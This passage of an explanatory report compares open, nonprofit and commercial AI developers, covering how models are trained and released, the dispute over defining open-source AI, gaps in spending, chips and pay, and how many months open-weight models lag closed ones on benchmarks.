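# Open and Nonprofit AI Projects as Alternatives to Commercial Labs, Their Resources and Their Perceived Risks

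## What counts as an open, nonprofit or commercial AI project?

Open and nonprofit AI projects try to build artificial intelligence outside the few companies that make the most capable systems, or publish AI systems so that anyone can run them. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its models together with the data and code behind them. Two Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre do the same with public money, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release their trained models without the data and code used to make them. People often call all of these projects "open source AI", but they differ more than the label suggests, and their safety and ability to compete vary considerably from one project to another.

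### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training software sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Anyone with a copy of the final weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is why so much of the argument about openness concerns the weights.

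The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that need different resources. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet, which can take a lot of human labour. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns of language and fact. The main expense of pretraining is compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and it can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. To make it usable, developers post-train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward the better attempts. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but more people to write examples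 and judge outputs, although developers now generate some of this material artificially.

Once a model is in service, answering each user's question takes more compute, which is called inference. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute per question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and $3 billion on training. A developer that publishes its model's weights can avoid much of the cost of inference, because the people who download the weights pay to run the model themselves.

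Ai2 is one of the few developers that publish what resources each stage used. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, gives about 47 days for pretraining on up to 1,024 chips and a cost of $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip. That cost leaves out most of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) also counts experiments, trial data mixtures and failed runs. It gives a total of 8.34 million chip-hours for the whole family, with 82 percent used for development and the rest for the final versions. At $2 an hour, the total comes to nearly $17 million, excluding another 4.9 million hours on different chips in the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic training data.

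Post-training took far more computation for reasoning models. Morrison and colleagues report that, beyond the stages the two models shared, the larger reasoning model took about 97,000 chip-hours, while its counterpart, which follows instructions without long reasoning, took about 7,000. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning models generated attempts that averaged over 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and for the larger model, generating them used 87 percent of the energy in this phase. The shared base model still took by far the most computation of the final runs, at 1.1 million chip-hours.

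Commercial developers seem to divide their compute similarly. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and in roughly the following year 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The margins of error are wide because they had to infer the cost of the training runs from the amount of computation in each model. Still, the advertised training cost of a model, open or closed, is a poor guide to what its developer spent.

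### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes an AI agent when developers add software that lets it act, for instance through a browser or a terminal, and that stores notes for it between steps. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model proposes a first step, such as a web search. The software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which then proposes the next step. This loop repeats until the task is done or the agent stops without finishing, often with little human checking between steps.

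The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software scaffolding. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, calls it the agentic harness, and reported in July 2026 that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model. An agent can be only partly open, since its model and harness may come from different developers on different terms. For example, a company can run a freely downloadable model inside a proprietary harness. By contrast, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents a small research agent whose weights, code and data are all public. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments.

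### Who owns the project

Ownership determines who may take money out of a project and whom its managers must satisfy. A nonprofit such as Ai2 can charge fees and pay salaries, but it has no shareholders and may not distribute profits, so it depends on gifts, grants and its own earnings. Public projects run largely on state budgets. One example is the Swiss model Apertus, which researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL develop with partner institutions and train at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are ordinary private companies and can seek a return for their investors.

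OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company in American law. Such a company can raise capital and pay dividends like any other, but its charter states a public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' interests. Some people mistake these companies for nonprofits because of the name.

### What the project releases

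How openly a model is released is a separate question from who owns it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the two most common types of release. A closed model takes in text through an interface such as a chat window, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. For an open-weight model, the developer supplies the complete weights, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Users can therefore see the probability the model assigns to every possible continuation, as well as its answer. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually with checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from different points in training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents a recent example, a set of five small base models with checkpoints and training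 code, meant for researchers with modest compute who want to study how models learn.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts AI models into seven levels of access, from those that no outsider can use to those that are fully open. It places Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models that programmers can access through code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 one level higher because customers could also fine-tune it (train it further for their own needs). DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 count as open-weight. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research collaboration, is just short of fully open because its licence restricts its use, although anyone can download its weights, data and code.

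An outsider can do different things with a model at each of these steps. With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own machines and fine-tune it on patient records without the records leaving the building. But it cannot trace a strange answer back to the training data, which it does not have. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites a study that needed more than weights, in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of Ai2's Olmo and observed what the model memorised and forgot. Companies seldom allow this kind of work on their models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they hold parts back to keep a competitive edge, and *Open-Source Multimodal Moxin Models with Moxin-VLM and Moxin-VLA* (2025) lists DeepSeek's models among those that often come without their training data.

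The table places some current projects on both scales.

| Project | Owner | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo (Ai2) | US nonprofit | Weights, training data, code and checkpoints |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Weights, code and public training data |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Weights, without the full training data |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Private Chinese company | Weights, without the full training data |
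| Instella (AMD) | US chipmaker with public shareholders | Weights, data recipes and training code |
| GPT (OpenAI) | US public benefit corporation | Use through OpenAI's service; weights for a few models |
| Claude (Anthropic) | US public benefit corporation | Use through Anthropic's service and its partners |

A project's legal form is weak evidence of what it will publish. *Instella* (2025) describes a commercial chipmaker's model release that is nearly as complete as Ai2's. The model has only 3 billion parameters, so releasing it gives competitors little they would want, and the company makes its money from chips. OpenAI also released open-weight models in 2025, its first since 2019.

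### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the definition of "open source" that has been accepted for ordinary software for decades. In 2024 it published version 1.0 of a definition for AI, which requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable in practice, the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

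To meet the requirement for data information, a developer has to share whatever training data it lawfully can, and list the rest of the public data and any data for sale, with directions for getting them. It need only describe data that it cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble an equivalent set from its own patients. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this exception by arguing that laws that permit training on a text often forbid sharing it, and that requiring developers to release every document would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while closed competitors trained on everything else.

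Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without its actual data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes this point as contested and keeps "fully open source" as a separate, stricter category. Apertus would meet the stricter standard too, since *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states that every training dataset is public, though users must fetch some of them from the original providers. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* goes further than the critics, saying that the definition did not gain support and that rating each component of a model separately is probably better. The Open Source Initiative itself has reopened the discussion with a series of meetings on the definition's future, announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

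Few well-known models meet the OSI's definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe the OSI calls for. This finding applies only to prominent models. When OSI volunteers tested the definition on existing systems, Ai2's OLMo passed, as did Pythia from the nonprofit EleutherAI, two models from the LLM360 project and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed. The OSI does not treat these results as certifications, and they concern older models, but they show that developers can meet the standard.

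Licences add to the confusion because they cover only what the developer chose to publish. A model can have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) even if its training set is secret. Half of the ten most-used open models have an OSI-approved licence, according to the organisation's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

### The claims to test

The most common objection to open and nonprofit projects is that they cannot match the resources of commercial labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone. Some projects do not try to match them. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said in CSCS's announcement (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private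 companies". Supporters of open models concede part of the objection when they ask for more money, as the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) does in backing a call for American investment. But people who raise this objection usually do not distinguish open projects from nonprofit ones. DeepSeek publishes its weights but can raise money as a company, so its results are poor evidence of what Ai2 could do on grants.

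A related claim is that funding decides which work gets done, because companies study what they can sell and nonprofits study what donors will fund. If so, the source of funding would also affect how much safety research gets done. Single cases are weak evidence for or against this claim. For example, the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, which fits the idea that public money produces public services, but the canton could have run any capable open-weight model on its own machines.

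The remaining claim, that agents and open models are dangerous, combines two separate concerns. Agents act on their own, so people have less time to step in before a mistake does harm. This applies as much to a closed agent from OpenAI as to an open one from Ai2. Open models raise concern because nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and no company monitors how they use the model. This is also true of weights released by a well-intentioned nonprofit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. It also warns that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can add up to a substantial increase.

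## How large is the resource gap?

OpenAI spent roughly $21 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that made the Pythia models, had an annual budget of under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). If OpenAI spent at that rate for a year, it would spend about 28,000 times as much as EleutherAI. Much of the extra money pays for things EleutherAI does not attempt, such as serving hundreds of millions of users, so the ratio is a poor measure of the gap in research. The gaps in research budgets, chips and salaries are smaller but still very large.

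### What the companies spend

In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company had third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Adding the two gives the OpenAI figure of $20.9 billion in implied costs.

Anthropic has disclosed more because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November 2026 it added third-quarter results to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. As quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term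 compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Over the first nine months of 2026 it spent about $34.5 billion, based on the revenue and operating loss that *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) takes from the same filing.

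An "adjusted" loss leaves out some costs, and each company chooses which. Anthropic leaves out the donation charges and stock-based pay, the shares it gives employees on top of their salaries. On that basis, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15 percent. The adjustment therefore removed about $3.1 billion in costs, nearly a fifth of its operating expenses. If OpenAI also leaves out stock-based pay, as technology companies commonly do, its full costs were higher than $21 billion.

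Net losses can make a lab look poorer than it is. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year in the same way, and reports that the company had $131 billion on hand after raising $141 billion.

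The two sides also raise money on different scales. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. The largest gift that The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists is $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman to MIT for a college of computing, and Paul Allen endowed Ai2 with $125 million. Even at the lowest price, the share sale would raise about 160 times as much as the MIT gift.

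### One grant against one company

Ai2's OMAI project, which builds open models for science, has $152 million to spend over five years. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were $20.9 billion, or about $9.5 million an hour. At that rate, OpenAI would spend OMAI's five-year award in about 16 hours. The table applies the same rate to other sums.

| Sum | Amount | Time for OpenAI to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
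| EleutherAI's annual budget, early 2025 | Under $3 million | Under 20 minutes |
| Compute for the whole Olmo 3 family, at $2 a chip-hour | About $17 million | Just under 2 hours |
| OMAI, five years | $152 million | 16 hours |
| Schwarzman's gift to MIT | $350 million | 37 hours |

These comparisons overstate the research gap, because OpenAI's total includes the cost of answering users' questions, selling the product and running the business. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's accounts to break down the company's 2025 spending. Of about $9.7 billion, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls the estimate somewhat speculative, but Anthropic's later filing also shows more compute spending on R&D than on serving customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows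 most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

Research compute thus took about 42 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025. If the share at OpenAI is similar, its research compute costs about $4 million an hour, and the OMAI award would cover 38 hours of it. This is a fairer comparison than the 16 hours, though it slightly understates the gap because it leaves out what OpenAI pays its researchers.

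Companies that release open weights also have far more money than the nonprofits. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, published their accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's summary of those accounts, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, more than OMAI will receive in five years, and MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months. EleutherAI could not pay for a week of Z.ai's research compute. Yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes such companies as "compute-poor", because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

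### Chips

To compare companies that use different hardware, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts their chips into a common unit, the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Given the power each generation of chips draws, 1.9 gigawatts corresponds to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer.

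| Who | Chips available | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million H100 equivalents | Everything it owns, with perhaps slightly under half for Google DeepMind |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | Everything it owns, including chips that select posts and advertisements |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented for research, training and inference |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | Rented for the same purposes |
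| xAI | About 600,000 to 700,000 | Owned and rented |
| Ai2 | Up to 1,024 H100s | One pretraining run, for Olmo 3 |
| Typical academic researcher | About 4 | What one person could use at a time in 2024 |

The company estimates are for the end of 2025, and the gap has almost certainly grown since. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple over the year. If it did, OpenAI would have close to 7 million H100 equivalents by now.

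At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to supply the 8.34 million chip-hours used for the whole Olmo 3 family in less than five hours. No company would develop models that way, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they design the next, and most of the chips are busy with other work. But OpenAI could run many projects of Olmo's size at the same time, while Ai2 has to choose which to pursue.

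University researchers have much less than Ai2. The last row of the table comes from a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). The survey also found that 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The final training of the larger Olmo 3 base model used 1.1 million chip-hours, which would take 31 years on four H100s running day and night.

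Some universities are much better off than others. The United States has shared national computing resources for academics, but Allen and Taufer report that about 71 percent of the users from 2014 to 2023 worked at the country's most research-intensive universities. Research money is also concentrated. Among American computing departments that grant doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of one survey, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Averages for academia therefore obscure the difference between the few departments that can run sizeable experiments and the many that cannot.

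Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had only 10 to 15 percent. Cloud companies rent out much of the rest, so outsiders with money can still get chips. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. After such a rise, a nonprofit with a fixed grant can rent about a quarter fewer hours.

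### Who makes the notable models

A decade ago, universities produced most new AI models. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable ones, according to Allen and Taufer. Epoch AI, which keeps the list of notable models, found none from that year that originated in academia.

That figure depends on how Epoch AI defines a notable model, which is one that improves on the best result on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, matters historically or has many users. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) argues that these criteria favour large general-purpose models and miss most of the AI that hospitals, factories and banks use, which is often small and built for one purpose. Hugging Face looked at a wider range of models and found training costs from a few thousand dollars to a few tens of millions, sometimes shared between several organisations.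 Several recent frontier models cost more than $100 million to train. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that cheap ones are good enough. Still, its cost range includes Olmo 3 and shows that a nonprofit budget can pay for useful models.

The figure shows that universities have largely stopped building the models that attract the most attention, and that few people outside companies can now repeat the experiments behind them. It does not count against open models as such, because "industry" includes DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that researchers without industrial amounts of compute can study small models and efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge what a company claims about its largest systems.

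### Pay

Few people can train a large model, and companies pay them far more than nonprofits do. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that employees' pay had tripled or quadrupled when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google hired them away. Ted Schmitt, a senior director at Ai2, which has about 200 staff, said its engineers could almost certainly earn more at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Managers of nonprofits have reason to stress how much their staff give up, but figures on company pay make these claims plausible. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. At DeepSeek it is $100,000 to $200,000, so even a successful commercial developer of open models pays much less than the leading American labs. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjustment for purchasing power.

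Some people accept lower pay for work they believe in. When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, its co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. Schmitt said that Ai2 benefits from the same motive, but that it "only goes so far". Ai2 also has more competition than it did in 2015, because OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a public mission, a high salary and shares.

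Biderman turned down a prominent venture capitalist's promise to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its nonprofit status. The money could have paid a small team commercial salaries, but it would have bought only about a day of OpenAI's research compute at 2026 rates.

### Why the gap feeds itself

Marciniak describes how an early lead in compute can grow. More compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. The article reviews other work and does not measure the effect's strength, but Anthropic's accounts are consistent with it. The company's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, according to Epoch AI. By November it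 had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, which Rijo says run over the next two decades. Nearly all of that is for compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud.

Large buyers can also get compute more cheaply through long-term contracts. Anthropic expects its contracts to replace the expensive compute it now rents at short notice. A nonprofit funded one grant at a time will find it hard to promise payments for ten or twenty years, so it is more likely to pay the higher short-term price, despite having less money.

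Revenue funds only part of this growth. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue covered less than half of its costs, so the company depended on capital from investors who expect profits later. Nonprofits cannot offer investors a return, and those that publish their weights also give up income that a popular model would otherwise bring. If a million people download an Olmo model, Ai2 may gain reputation and perhaps a better chance of its next grant, but it earns nothing from the downloads.

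Universities have a milder version of the same problem. Allen and Taufer argue that institutions with proposal writers, good equipment and staff free from teaching win more grants, then use the grants to add more of all three. Grants have also become harder to win. In the 2025 financial year, the US National Science Foundation made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent.

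The growth of the leading companies could slow down. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 144 percent in the second, and that price cuts and discounts reduced its sales by about $600 million. The supply of chips also limits growth. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent of it. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and Epoch AI doubts that the supply could keep up without a dramatic acceleration in the whole economy. Slower growth at the leading companies would make the gap widen more slowly, but it would narrow only if the nonprofits grew faster than the companies, and nothing in their present funding suggests that they will.

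### Scarcity inside the companies

Nguyen (2025), in *Video Understanding*, a doctoral thesis from the National University of Singapore, calls it a misconception that industrial labs face few constraints and says that most companies watch their costs closely. Nguyen has worked in industry and repeats a story about a Google team that ranks employees by their infrastructure spending each week and emails the biggest spenders. This is weak evidence about frontier labs because it rests on one person's experience and a second-hand anecdote, and Nguyen partly exempts companies such as OpenAI and Google from the argument.

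The prices companies pay for chips support the objection better. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term compute, which it is unlikely to have done if its cheaper contracts had supplied enough. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another. Experiments use most of the compute at AI companies, so a shortage probably means that their researchers have more ideas than they can test, and that they compete with paying customers for chips.

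The objection is right that compute is scarce in industry too, and researchers who join a frontier lab can't run every experiment they want. But that scarcity is weak evidence about the size of the gap. A team at Anthropic that has to wait for its share of a million chips can still attempt experiments that would take an academic with four chips longer than a career.

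## Does the resource gap become a gap in what the models can do?

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from their developers' budgets. At the start of December 2026, the strongest of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well on general tests as the best closed model had three months earlier. Most other estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind. But almost all of these models come from companies. The best-known nonprofit model, Ai2's Olmo 3, is more than a year behind.

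### How to measure the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open model matching it. Researchers measure it by taking an open model's score on a test and finding the first closed model that scored at least as high. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

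The other common measure is the difference in scores on a single day, which can change abruptly when a company releases a new model. On 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi had scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index. Kimi was now well behind the leader, although its own performance had not declined.

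Measuring the gap in months can give a very different impression of a model from measuring it in points. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached in March. But Claude Fable 5 had since scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was nine points below the best closed model at the time.

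### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Mozilla's September 2026 report gives the average gap between open and closed models as eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about four months. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The eight-point and four-month figures seem inconsistent. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, which implies that the best closed models were gaining 13 to 14 points a year. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

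Both of Mozilla's figures come from an analysis that Epoch AI published in May 2026, and most of the discrepancy comes from a lenient rule for when an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent closed leader that was not significantly better. To test for significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. The open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples, even if it was probably still worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

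The remaining difference is small. Dividing by a yearly rate assumes steady growth, but closed models improve in jumps. The eight-point gap is also uncertain. Its 90 percent interval is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of how much earlier a closed model first reached the open model's level. Mozilla also reports a five-point gap on 1 September 2026. That would be about four months at the same rate of growth, but it describes only the models available that day.

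### What other tests show

Mozilla made its own estimate with data from METR, a nonprofit that times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's limit as the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. By Mozilla's calculation, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and their limit was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so open models were 4.4 months behind. Their limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this forecast is weakly supported because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

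Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. That lag is longer than the model's 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. For cybersecurity, CAISI's closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, reports Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

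The measured lag of open models is longest on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, and finds a lag about twice as long on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the test questions can end up in training data by accident. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune more aggressively, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

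| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general tests, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, same tests and date | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, early 2026, within the margin of error | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | The same, with a higher score required | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general tests | 6 months |
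| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo at Ai2, gives a longer range than any of these. In *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. This is an expert's overall impression, but it fits the private benchmarks better than the public ones.

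It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI found the lag in cybersecurity narrowing. Single releases can also mislead. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called that model, released in July 2026, the closest to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka took the 93-day measurement.

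### The leading open-weight models come from companies

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October, Lambert (2026) gave Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as examples of developers that release weights, and Ai2, EleutherAI, the company Hugging Face and the Marin project as examples of fully open developers. None of the models in the table above comes from these last four.

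The companies have business reasons for giving models away. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models, hoping they will increase demand for its chips. A small lag therefore shows what a company can do with perhaps a tenth of a frontier lab's compute. It is weak evidence of what nonprofits can do, since they have far less.

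Money does not guarantee a small lag either. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo was still the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure.

### How far behind are fully open models?

The newest model on Lambert's list of important fully open releases is Olmo 3, from November 2025. Ai2's later releases, such as the research agent DR Tulu 2, are small or specialised. Even if Olmo 3 had matched the best closed model when it came out, it would now be more than a year behind.

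In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, written on leaving the institute in 2026, Lambert says that Olmo obviously performed far below the frontier, even compared with models of similar size. Epoch AI rates it higher, saying that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. The judgements may differ partly because of the tests used and their dates, since Lambert wrote after competitors had released newer models. Lambert's view probably deserves more weight, because it comes from someone who helped build Olmo and had good reason to praise it.

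Size explains part of the gap. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, almost 90 times as many. In September 2026 Mozilla used Artificial Analysis scores to compare the best models that people could run on different kinds of hardware. The best model for a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best for a single chip was 23 points below. Olmo 3 can run on a single large chip, so if Lambert is right about how it compares with other models of its size, it is more than 23 points below the top.

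Lambert is most pessimistic about post-training recipes, the data, code and settings used in post-training. Lambert writes that the fully open recipes are "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further back. Companies are making quick gains from new methods, such as training models on long tasks with tools, and do not publish the full details. Lambert's judgement is not based on a measurement, but Ai2's history supports it. Lambert says the institute was too slow to react to reasoning models, although it had used similar methods in an earlier project, Tülu 3. It also planned to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but finished in November, a delay about as long as the whole lag of the best open-weight models.

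The lag matters little for some purposes. Lambert met many graduate students who were building on Olmo because they could study its whole training process. An experiment on how a model learns from its data can be useful even if the model is a year out of date, but a company choosing a coding assistant would usually pick something newer.

### How a poorer lab can stay close

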